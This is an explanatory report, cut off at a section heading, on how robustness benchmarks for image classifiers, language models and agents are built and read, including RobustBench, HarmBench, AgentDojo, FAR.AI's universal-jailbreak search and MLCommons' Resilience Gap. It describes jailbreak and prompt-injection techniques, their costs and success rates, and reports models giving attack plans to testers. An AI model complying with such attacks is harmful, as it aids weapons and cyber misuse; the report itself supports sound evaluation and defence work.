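# Using robustness benchmarks to decide when and how to harden an AI model

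## What a robustness score measures and which decisions depend on it

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine-learning model performs when someone is trying to make it fail. An ordinary benchmark measures how well the model does on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Developers often run both, and they face hard decisions when the results conflict.

Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads a customer's email and acts on it. The assistant completes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks. When testers hide instructions in incoming emails, it follows them in 30 of 100 trials. The company can release the assistant anyway, retrain it, put filters and permission checks around it, or hold it back. The 30% figure is relevant to all of these options but isn't enough to choose between them, and the company can't use it without knowing how the testers got it. If they worked from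 an old list of known tricks, a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 30% of the time. If the program that counted successes included some failed attacks, the true figure is lower.

### The terms

Every robustness score assumes a particular attacker. The *threat model* describes what that attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. For the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who wants the customer's contact list, can send email, cannot see inside the model and has a week to work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs. The attacker's knowledge makes a large practical difference. A "white-box"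 attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate with them, while a "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

For image classifiers, researchers usually summarize the attacker's powers as a *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, often written ε (epsilon). A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3% of the range.

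*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that a model handles correctly. A classifier that gets 94 of 100 unaltered photographs right has a clean accuracy of 94%. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still handles correctly when an attacker alters each input within a stated limit. If an attacker with the 8/255 budget can make the classifier get 19 of those 94 photographs wrong, its robust accuracy is 75%.

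With language models and agents (models that use tools such as email or a browser), testers more often report the *attack success rate*. This is either the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of attacked tasks on which at least one attack does. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker tries 50 prompts on each of 100 forbidden requests and exactly one prompt per request succeeds, the success rate is 2% by prompt and 100% by request.

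This work mostly concerns two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is an attack by the user, who writes input meant to get a model to produce what its safety rules forbid, for example by presenting a request for weapons advice as a scene in a novel. A *prompt injection* consists of instructions that override those of the developer or user. These instructions are often hidden in content the model reads, in which case the user is usually the victim. For example, an attacker might add a line to a web page to make a shopping agent buy something else.

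A model or program called the *judge* then decides whether the attack worked. It may be a second language model that reads each answer and marks it harmful or harmless, or a few lines of code that check whether an email went out.

A *static attack set* is a fixed list of attacks written before the defence under test, such as a file of jailbreak prompts collected last year. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against a particular defence, for instance by studying a new filter and rewording a prompt until it passes. The two can produce very different scores. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, though most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

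### How RobustBench standardised the test for images

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, where the central problem was finding a test people could trust. By 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them), but it was often unclear which proposed defences worked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard, described in *RobustBench* (2021), to identify the ones that did.

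The difficulty starts with the definition. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{for every}\ \delta\ \text{with}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's alteration and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The trouble lies in "for every". Nobody can try every permitted alteration, and the exact calculation is intractable in general, even for some very small networks. So testers attack each image and count the survivors. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but an unsuccessful one proves nothing, because a better attack might have worked. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a flattering score.

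Weak attacks turned out to be common. The usual tool was projected gradient descent (PGD), which calculates the small pixel changes that would most increase the model's error, takes a step in that direction, brings the picture back within the budget and repeats. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures partly to a step size that researchers set by hand and partly to the way it measured error. When a model is extremely confident, that measure becomes so flat that the computer rounds its slope to zero, and PGD can't tell how to change the picture. When they divided a published model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, PGD went from useless to effective.

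Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Two are improved versions of PGD that start with large steps, then halve the step size and resume from the best point so far when progress stalls. One of these two also uses a measure of error that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest alteration to the image that changes the model's answer. Square Attack is black-box and doesn't use slopes, so it can break models whose only defense is hiding their slopes. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

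Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench took AutoAttack as its standard and fixed the budgets: 8/255 per colour value for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny pictures, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. For the CIFAR sets there is also a budget of 0.5 on the overall size of the change, the so-called ℓ2 distance. To keep the scores comparable, Croce and colleagues limited which models could enter:

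- The model's output must respond smoothly enough to its input to give an attacker a slope to follow.
- The same input must always produce the same calculation, with no random element.
- The model must not run an optimisation procedure of its own while it classifies.

Defences that break these rules often make the standard attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The rules also exclude some defences that do improve robustness, which Croce and colleagues accepted to keep the score reliable.

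AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that meet the benchmark's rules. One admitted model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts. They had reason to suspect the first result because Square Attack, a black-box attack, had beaten the white-box attacks, which should have had the advantage. The software now prints a warning whenever this happens. Croce and colleagues also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks against any entry, and the leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. RobustBench's website describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

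The leaderboard is now mostly a historical record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models on it, but the CIFAR-10 entries all date from 2018 to 2024. The most robust of those entries has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under the 8/255 budget. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as March of that year and the last packaged release as April. AutoAttack itself is still in use, however. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new defence for image classifiers, uses it and calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

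### Why language models are harder to score

Very little of that applies to text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image models, where researchers had not solved them either.

One obstacle is that text is discrete. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two words, so a gradient-based attack has to keep jumping to the nearest real word and becomes much less effective. The search also takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known automated jailbreak method, runs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Rando and colleagues observe that the best attacks often come from human experts, so testers have no equivalent of AutoAttack for text.

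The set of possible attacks is open as well. A budget makes sense for images because a large enough change to the picture also changes the right answer. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, since a model should withhold the forbidden answer whatever the prompt looks like. The attacker can write at any length, in any style, over many turns. There is therefore no equivalent of "every alteration within ε", and an attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

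Failure is harder to define for generated text than for photograph labels, because whether a paragraph is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, so the score means little without a measure of how useful the model still is. Companies also update their hosted models without notice, so two teams may be testing different systems under the same name.

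Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark, to standardise jailbreak testing. They wrote 510 harmful behaviours, 400 with text only and the rest with images, covering areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Each method generates test cases for a behaviour, the model answers, and a judge marks whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of test cases that succeed. They also fixed the length of the answers, after finding that this setting alone could change the success rates in earlier work by up to 30%.

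HarmBench trains a language model to judge most behaviours. This judge counts a model's attempt at a harmful task as a success for the attacker, even if, for example, the malicious code it wrote would not run. This separates the model's willingness from its skill, which is sensible for testing refusal training, but a HarmBench score therefore does not measure how much damage the answers could do.

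Researchers disagree about how far to trust such judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers to HarmBench requests and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. Part of the apparent success of some attacks came from the judge's mistakes. An attack that samples up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one that looks most harmful will eventually find a harmless answer that the judge labels harmful. The human labels covered only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over all answers should be higher. But an attack success rate counts the flagged answers, so errors in judging them directly affect the score.

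A language model's robustness score can make the model look safer than it is if the attacks are weak, or less safe if the judge labels harmless responses as harmful.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection, avoids the second problem by using code to check the agent's actions. It simulates workplaces with email, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging, and includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether the money moved or the message went out. A language-model judge would be a poor choice here, since an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

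Debenedetti and colleagues report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The three are best read together because a weak agent can look secure. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, plausibly because less capable models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

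Unlike RobustBench, AgentDojo is still actively used to test new models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 combinations of task and attack goal, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it on 13 models from six providers. Its designers meant it as a framework that others would extend with adaptive attacks. A team that runs only the supplied attacks is using a static attack set.

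### Decisions that draw on the scores

The simplest use of robustness benchmarks is to find and fix weaknesses before release. For this purpose, the individual failures matter more than the percentage, because a developer can often see what ten successful attacks have in common.

The percentage is most useful when the developer has to choose a remedy. Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly, whereas a filter or a permission check limits what reaches the model or what it can do. To choose between them, the developer needs the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as on attacked ones. Bunzel gives the example of a hardened classifier with 84% accuracy on ordinary inputs. If an unhardened model would have reached 86%, the loss may be acceptable in return for the protection, but if it would have reached 94%,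 the hardened model may be unusable. Published robustness results seldom include the unhardened model's accuracy.

Scores also feed several more routine decisions:

- which of several models to buy or build on, where the comparison is fair only if all of them faced the same attacks and the same judge;
- whether a new version has become easier to attack than the last one, a job for which a static attack set is often good enough;
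- what an agent may do without asking, for example whether it can send email or only draft it;
- whether to pay for adaptive testing by skilled people before going further.

Deciding whether to release a model requires more from a robustness score than any other decision. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in deployment, because real attackers aren't limited to small pixel changes. Rando and colleagues grant that newer language models may be harder to attack in general, but argue that security against the worst attacks has barely improved. A score for average attacks is somewhat useful to a company mainly worried about casual misuse, but of very little use if a single successful attack could be a disaster.

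There is also no official passing score. Vassilev and colleagues tie robustness to risk, which combines how much an attack threatens a system with how severe the outcome would be. They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends heavily on the application. For example, a 30% attack success rate poses a different risk for an assistant that can only draft replies than for one that can pay invoices.

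## Choosing a benchmark that fits the threat

A developer should choose a threat model before looking at any leaderboard, because two benchmarks can share a name and still cover different attackers. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard includes a version of HarmBench that sends harmful requests to the model directly, whereas the original benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues applied jailbreak methods to them. The direct version is fine for a company worried about people who simply ask for help with a crime, but a company worried about jailbreaks would learn very little from it.

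### Who attacks and what they can change

Someone planning a single crime may need only one good answer. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with this kind of attacker in mind. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the testers asked two of the models for help with a mass-casualty bomb and the other two for help attacking the electrical grid, and got a feasible plan from each in under 12 hours. For this threat, the useful measures are whether a persistent person succeeds and how long it takes. An attack success rate averaged over hundreds of requests can mislead, because a model with a low average may still help with the one request that matters.

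A group with many questions wants a technique it can reuse on almost any request, so a developer worried about such groups should look for a benchmark that counts reusable jailbreaks rather than isolated successes. The developer of the email assistant needs a prompt-injection benchmark such as AgentDojo, because the customer is the victim and neither kind of jailbreak score is much use.

The attacker's access matters as much as the goal. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a Chinese model complied with harmful requests 0.3% of the time, but up to 99.4% of the time when the attacker also wrote the opening of the model's answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and runs it on their own computer can do this. The 0.3% figure is therefore nearly useless to a company releasing such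 a model, while the 99.4% figure overstates the risk for a company that hosts its model and lets users write only their own messages.

### How many attempts they get and whether they adapt

Many benchmarks report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That suits a service that bans users after a refusal or two, but most attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

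$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, lists a 1.4% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra breaks within one attempt on requests about chemical weapons. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. The real figure could be much lower, since some requests may break the model every time and others never, in which case repeating a failed request gains nothing. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. A one-attempt score can't distinguish these cases, so a developer who expects persistent attackers needs a test that allows many attempts at the same request.

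The two ways of counting can give very different results in public contests. Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. It lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages alongside its newest contest, held in November 2026. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but 1,179 participants (26%) did so at least once.

The choice of attacks can move the score even further. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest that collected 1.8 million prompt injections against agents built on 22 models. Just over 60,000 of them worked, about 3%. The organisers then used this collection to build a benchmark, on which attacks succeed almost 100% of the time. The rates differ because the 3% is a share of everything participants tried, including failed ideas, while the benchmark is deliberately hard. A developer should use the benchmark to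 test whether an agent can withstand proven attacks, but should not use either rate to predict what share of future attacks will work.

A static attack set is a reasonable stand-in for people who copy jailbreaks from forums, but a poor one for people who adjust their approach, even if skilled humans wrote every line of it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes a test made from recorded conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of an AI model. HELM Safety has replayed 995 items from these conversations to 81 models. The original attackers could react to their model's replies, but the recorded prompts stay the same whatever a new model writes. A good score is evidence of resistance to those old conversations, so a developer who expects adaptive attackers has to test the system with fresh attacks, in the form in which it will run.

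### Average case, worst case or cost

Image researchers have a precise way to separate the average case from the worst. Robust accuracy measures the worst case. Probabilistic robustness is instead the chance that the classifier stays correct when somebody draws the alteration at random,

$$\text{probabilistic robustness at } x = \Pr_{\delta\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of alterations within the budget. Suppose one permitted alteration in 10,000 fools the classifier on a certain photograph. Its probabilistic robustness there is 99.99%, but the photograph still counts as a complete failure towards robust accuracy.

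Average robustness, also called probabilistic robustness, is the better guide for a camera that has to cope with dust and electrical noise, because nobody is choosing the disturbance. A 99.99% average can be misleading if an attacker can search for the one alteration that makes the model fail. *PRBench* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for training methods that aim at probabilistic robustness. It compares 13 methods on probabilistic and worst-case robustness, ordinary accuracy, efficiency and how well the gains generalise. Adversarial training, which targets the worst case, often improved probabilistic robustness too. A developer who needs both may therefore not have to choose between them, though it would be unwise to infer the worst-case figure from the average one.

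A pass-or-fail worst-case score does little to distinguish language models, because almost all of them fail. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, but the time required varied widely. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In one comparison, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes.

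The main argument for measuring the time or money needed to find a jailbreak is that a developer can compare the result with what a plausible attacker is able to spend, which isn't possible with a percentage. But this measure applies only to the first person who finds the jailbreak. If that person publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no time or money until the developer blocks it. The measure also leaves out how much damage the jailbreak could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system that addresses part of this problem. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the system would grade each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use.

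### How FAR.AI prices a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed public benchmark of this kind, built by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The team started with 67 known jailbreak techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself, for example inside a fictional document. Another 21 add supporting material such as a persona, 17 disguise the text by encoding it or turning it into an image, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. Developers tend to block famous prompts word for word, so the team rewrote the techniques and combined them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations.

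The researchers tested 1,500 attacks. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500. They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests state their harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical questions that outside experts reviewed to check that they had little legitimate use.

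Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated weak ones in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on 8 of the domain's requests, and keep it if at least half succeed.
2. Try it on 24 different requests, with the same threshold.
3. Run the survivors on all 72.

A combination that succeeds on at least three quarters of the 72 requests is a *universal jailbreak* for that model and domain. The high threshold excludes combinations that succeed only by luck and makes the count less sensitive to a few ambiguous requests.

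These results are from the week of July 13, 2026, except that the team tested Gemini two weeks earlier. The dollar figures are for the random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
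| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The expert's advantage was large. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. But both searches found largely the same models and domains to be weakest, so random search, which takes little effort, is a decent way to compare models even though it understates what a skilled attacker could do.

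The dollar figures need more care. The $58 is the total spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and ten near-copies of a single trick are less of a help in finding it than ten different tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who screens each combination cheaply, checks the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. Roughly,

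$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per attempt}\times\text{combinations tried}\times\text{attempts per combination}.$$

By this estimate, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 (chemical) and $206 (cyber), and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. Neither had a universal jailbreak for biology. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening would pay far more. For Gemini, the median across domains would rise from $393 to about $3,300. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried. The figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

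The $14,000 is a lower bound, because there were no successes from which to calculate an average. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, so an attacker searching at random would expect to try more than 300 before finding one. The bound comes from the price of that search. It depends on how long FAR.AI searched, and a longer search without a success would have raised it even if the models had stayed the same.

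FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less precise than the technical report. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, but Timm and colleagues counted any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and they found none for biology on Grok 4.5. The post's lowest price, $24 for Grok's cyber domain, is also an average per jailbreak found. For an attacker who wants just one, the estimate is the $206 given above.

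Grading errors probably make the counts too low. An attack counted as successful only if three automatic graders agreed that the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the graders marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of them would be recorded as working on about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. Like HarmBench's judge, the graders did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

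### Passing is a floor

Timm and colleagues turned the test into a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. To meet it, a model's safeguards must keep every known or easily found version of these jailbreaks from working reliably for weapons or cyberattacks. They argue that failing is conclusive, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop such attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence, and the launch post calls a clean result "not a certificate of safety".

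The benchmark's biggest omission is adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query the model and adjust to its replies. The team left them out because running one for every combination and request would have been too expensive. Adaptive attacks are most useful against well-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The benchmark is therefore good at identifying weak models but much less informative about the two that passed.

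GAO's testers got attack plans from ChatGPT and Claude in the spring, and around the start of July FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. These results would be compatible even if the models were identical, because getting a plan for one attack takes far less than finding a technique that works on three quarters of a domain. A company choosing a supplier could reasonably use the Minimal Standard to rule models out, but it would need other evidence before trusting a model with dangerous capabilities.

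A company should also check the results for the domain it cares about. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found in the expert search fell from 10 to 0 for biology, while the numbers for the other four domains stayed similar or rose. A single overall score would not show this difference. Timm and colleagues mostly ran models at or near their highest reasoning setting, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak, so a company that plans to use a cheaper setting should test that one.

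### Newer scores and harmless requests

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, and Gray Swan's tracker covers several of them. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards include both single messages and longer conversations, and each covers 54 models. In November 2026 the chance of a break within one attempt was:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
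| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

FAR.AI found zero universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards in July, and Gray Swan found a break rate of a few percent in November. This doesn't mean the safeguards got worse, because an attack that works on 3% of requests adds to Gray Swan's score but falls far short of FAR.AI's threshold. Gray Swan's number is the more sensitive one for a developer worried about any leak at all.

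Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on the test, deliberately or by accident. But it also means outsiders can't check whether the items resemble the attacks they expect.

Neither benchmark's headline score penalises a model for refusing too much. The Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced on December 1, does. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Four of its five parts are adapted from public tests. One of these is based on OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests on sensitive subjects that models often refuse by mistake (Stanford AIMS Lab, *OR-Bench*). Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth part, which tests whether models still refuse harmful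 requests under common jailbreak techniques.

However, combining the two rates can hide important differences. If the index were an average that counted refusals of harmful requests double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3. A model with rates of 90% and 88% would get the same score while letting through ten times as many harmful requests. Scale Labs avoids this problem on its leaderboard for FORTRESS, another test behind the index, by ranking models on risk and showing the over-refusal score next to it. Anyone using the Safety Index to make a decision should look up the separate rates.

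The index also compares different kinds of system. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, including any filters, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. Testing without classifiers is realistic if an attacker downloads the model, but too pessimistic for a company that will host it behind its own filters. Such a company should test the whole system. The Resilience Gap, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest fit for measuring how much worse that system behaves under attack than in ordinary use. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents it as a comparison under identical grading criteria.

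| Threat or concern | Kind of benchmark | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| People copying known jailbreaks | Static attack set, such as the Minimal Standard of Timm and colleagues | Attackers who adapt |
| A group that wants one jailbreak for many requests | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak, as in Timm and colleagues | Isolated harmful answers, and jailbreaks that others share for free |
| A user who gets only a try or two | Chance of a break within one attempt, as in Gray Swan | Persistence |
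| A skilled person with one goal | Hours that experts need to succeed, as in Davies | Attackers more skilled than the testers |
| Outsiders who plant instructions in what an agent reads | Prompt-injection tests that check the agent's actions, such as AgentDojo | Tools and attacks missing from the simulation |
| Misuse, where needless refusals also do harm | Combined score for harmful and harmless requests, as in Artificial Analysis | Which of the two rates produced the score |
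| Small deliberate changes to images | Robust accuracy, as in RobustBench | Changes outside the perturbation budget |
| Random noise in images | Probabilistic robustness, as in *PRBench* | Rare failures that an attacker could search for |

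## Measuring the gap between ordinary and attacked performance

MLCommons' Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses a system gives to ordinary prompts minus the share it gives when an attacker has rewritten those prompts as jailbreaks. In MLCommons' example, a model that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. The prompts in both runs concern hazards such as weapons or self-harm, but in the ordinary run the user asks without any tricks.

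MLCommons wants companies to use the gap in their regular risk reviews, so its accuracy matters. The only published results come from version 0.5 of its AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark, a draft that Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate Security*. They planned to release a full version 1.0 in early 2026. In February 2026 MLCommons instead published version 0.7, a method for classifying attacks with no new scores, and said explicitly that it was not a benchmark release (MLCommons, 2026). In June, MLCommons still listed only the v0.5 draft on its website, and v1.0 doesn't appear to have come out since.

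### How the benchmark works

The text version starts with 1,200 English seed prompts in 12 hazard categories, taken from the public practice set of MLCommons' existing safety benchmark. The procedure is:

1. Send each seed prompt to the model unchanged.
2. Have the judge label each answer violating or non-violating. The share of non-violating answers is the baseline safe rate.
3. Rewrite every seed prompt with every attack tactic, such as role-play, misdirection or translation, and send the rewritten prompts to the model.
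4. Have the same judge label the new answers. The judge also receives the original seed prompt, which makes a disguised request easier to recognise.
5. Subtract the safe rate under attack from the baseline safe rate.

Goel and colleagues keep the tactics secret but number them up to 19, which implies at least 22,800 attack prompts per model. Every prompt uses publicly known techniques and fits in a single message. The draft excludes attacks that a computer optimises against a model, so the attack set is static.

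Both runs need the same judge because a stricter judge in the second run would look like a drop in safety. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) changed only the judge, keeping the attacks and answers fixed, and found that the attack success rates from common open-source testing tools could change significantly. Goel and colleagues couldn't reuse the older safety benchmark's judge because that judge was built for tests where most answers are safe and couldn't process some of the longer attack prompts. They tested five replacements and chose a single language model with custom instructions.

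The benchmark also grades each safe rate by comparing the model with a reference system, a fairly small open-weight model. The percentage limits below come from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, and they imply that the reference system gave violating answers to about 15.4% of ordinary prompts.

| Grade | Violating answers compared with the reference system | Violating answers in v0.5 |
|---|---|---|
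| Excellent | Fixed limit, not a comparison | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | Over 46.3% |

### Results for 39 text models

The average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, which lowered the average grade from Good to Fair. The Resilience Gap was 19.81 points, calculated before rounding. All 39 models had a lower safe rate under attack; 29 dropped one grade, six dropped two, and four kept the same grade. No model scored above Good under attack.

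Lost grades are a crude measure of the gap. A model whose share of violating answers rose from 23% to 24% would lose a grade, while one whose share rose from 24% to 46% would keep its grade. A developer should compare the percentages instead.

The losses were similar across most kinds of hazard. In 11 of the 12 categories they were between 15 and 26 points. These four categories include the largest loss and the two smallest:

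| Hazard | Safe, ordinary | Safe, attacked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 52.87% | 6.41 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92% | 58.67% | 15.25 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90% | 56.38% | 23.51 |
| Hate | 88.90% | 63.19% | 25.71 |

The results can't help a reader choose a supplier, because Goel and colleagues don't name the models. They took open-weight models from a public ranking of August 2025 and skipped any that failed to run. The averages therefore describe open-weight models from more than a year ago and are weak evidence about the systems that leading companies host today.

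### How averaging hides the strongest attack

Safe rates depended far more on the tactic than on the hazard. The two strongest tactics greatly reduced safe rates, while the weakest had almost no effect overall. The effects also varied widely by model. Every tactic except the weakest cut at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points, and every tactic except the strongest raised at least one model's safe rate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduced 30 attacks and ran them under the same conditions, similarly found that the attack success rate on a single model could range from 0% to 94%, depending on the attack.

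The Resilience Gap gives every tactic equal weight, so weak tactics dilute the strong ones. Suppose a model is safe on 80% of ordinary prompts. Eighteen tactics make no difference, but the nineteenth reduces the safe rate to 20%. The average safe rate under attack is

$$\frac{18\times 80\%+20\%}{19}\approx 76.8\%,$$

so the gap is only 3.2 points. An attacker who knows about the nineteenth tactic will nonetheless get a violating answer four times out of five. Adding more useless tactics to the test would shrink the gap further without making the model any safer.

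Near-copies distort the average too. If ten of the 19 tactics were variants of role-play, the gap would mostly measure resistance to role-play. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, the paper behind v0.7, try to prevent this by sorting attacks into four families:

- small changes to the wording or spelling of a request
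- encodings and unusual formats
- open attempts to override the rules, including role-play
- requests that the attacker has split up, combined or reordered

Each attack belongs in exactly one category, so testers can sample the categories evenly and report a result for each. They can also keep the mix constant from one release to the next. If the mix changes, an apparent improvement may only mean that the new test contains fewer of the attacks that work.

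A developer should therefore look at the results for each tactic and pay most attention to the one that causes the largest drop. The largest of 19 measured drops is usually a little exaggerated, because chance has often added to it. Rerunning that tactic on new prompts gives a fairer figure.

There is also a stricter measure, which counts a seed prompt as broken if any tactic works on it. This is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it requires a very accurate judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers, as Goel and colleagues' judge did in testing, and its mistakes are independent. For a model that answers safely every time, the share of prompts that appear broken at least once is

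$$1-(1-0.297)^{19}\approx 99.9\%.$$

Real mistakes are probably not independent, which would lower this number, but the measure would still be useless until people had checked the flagged answers.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

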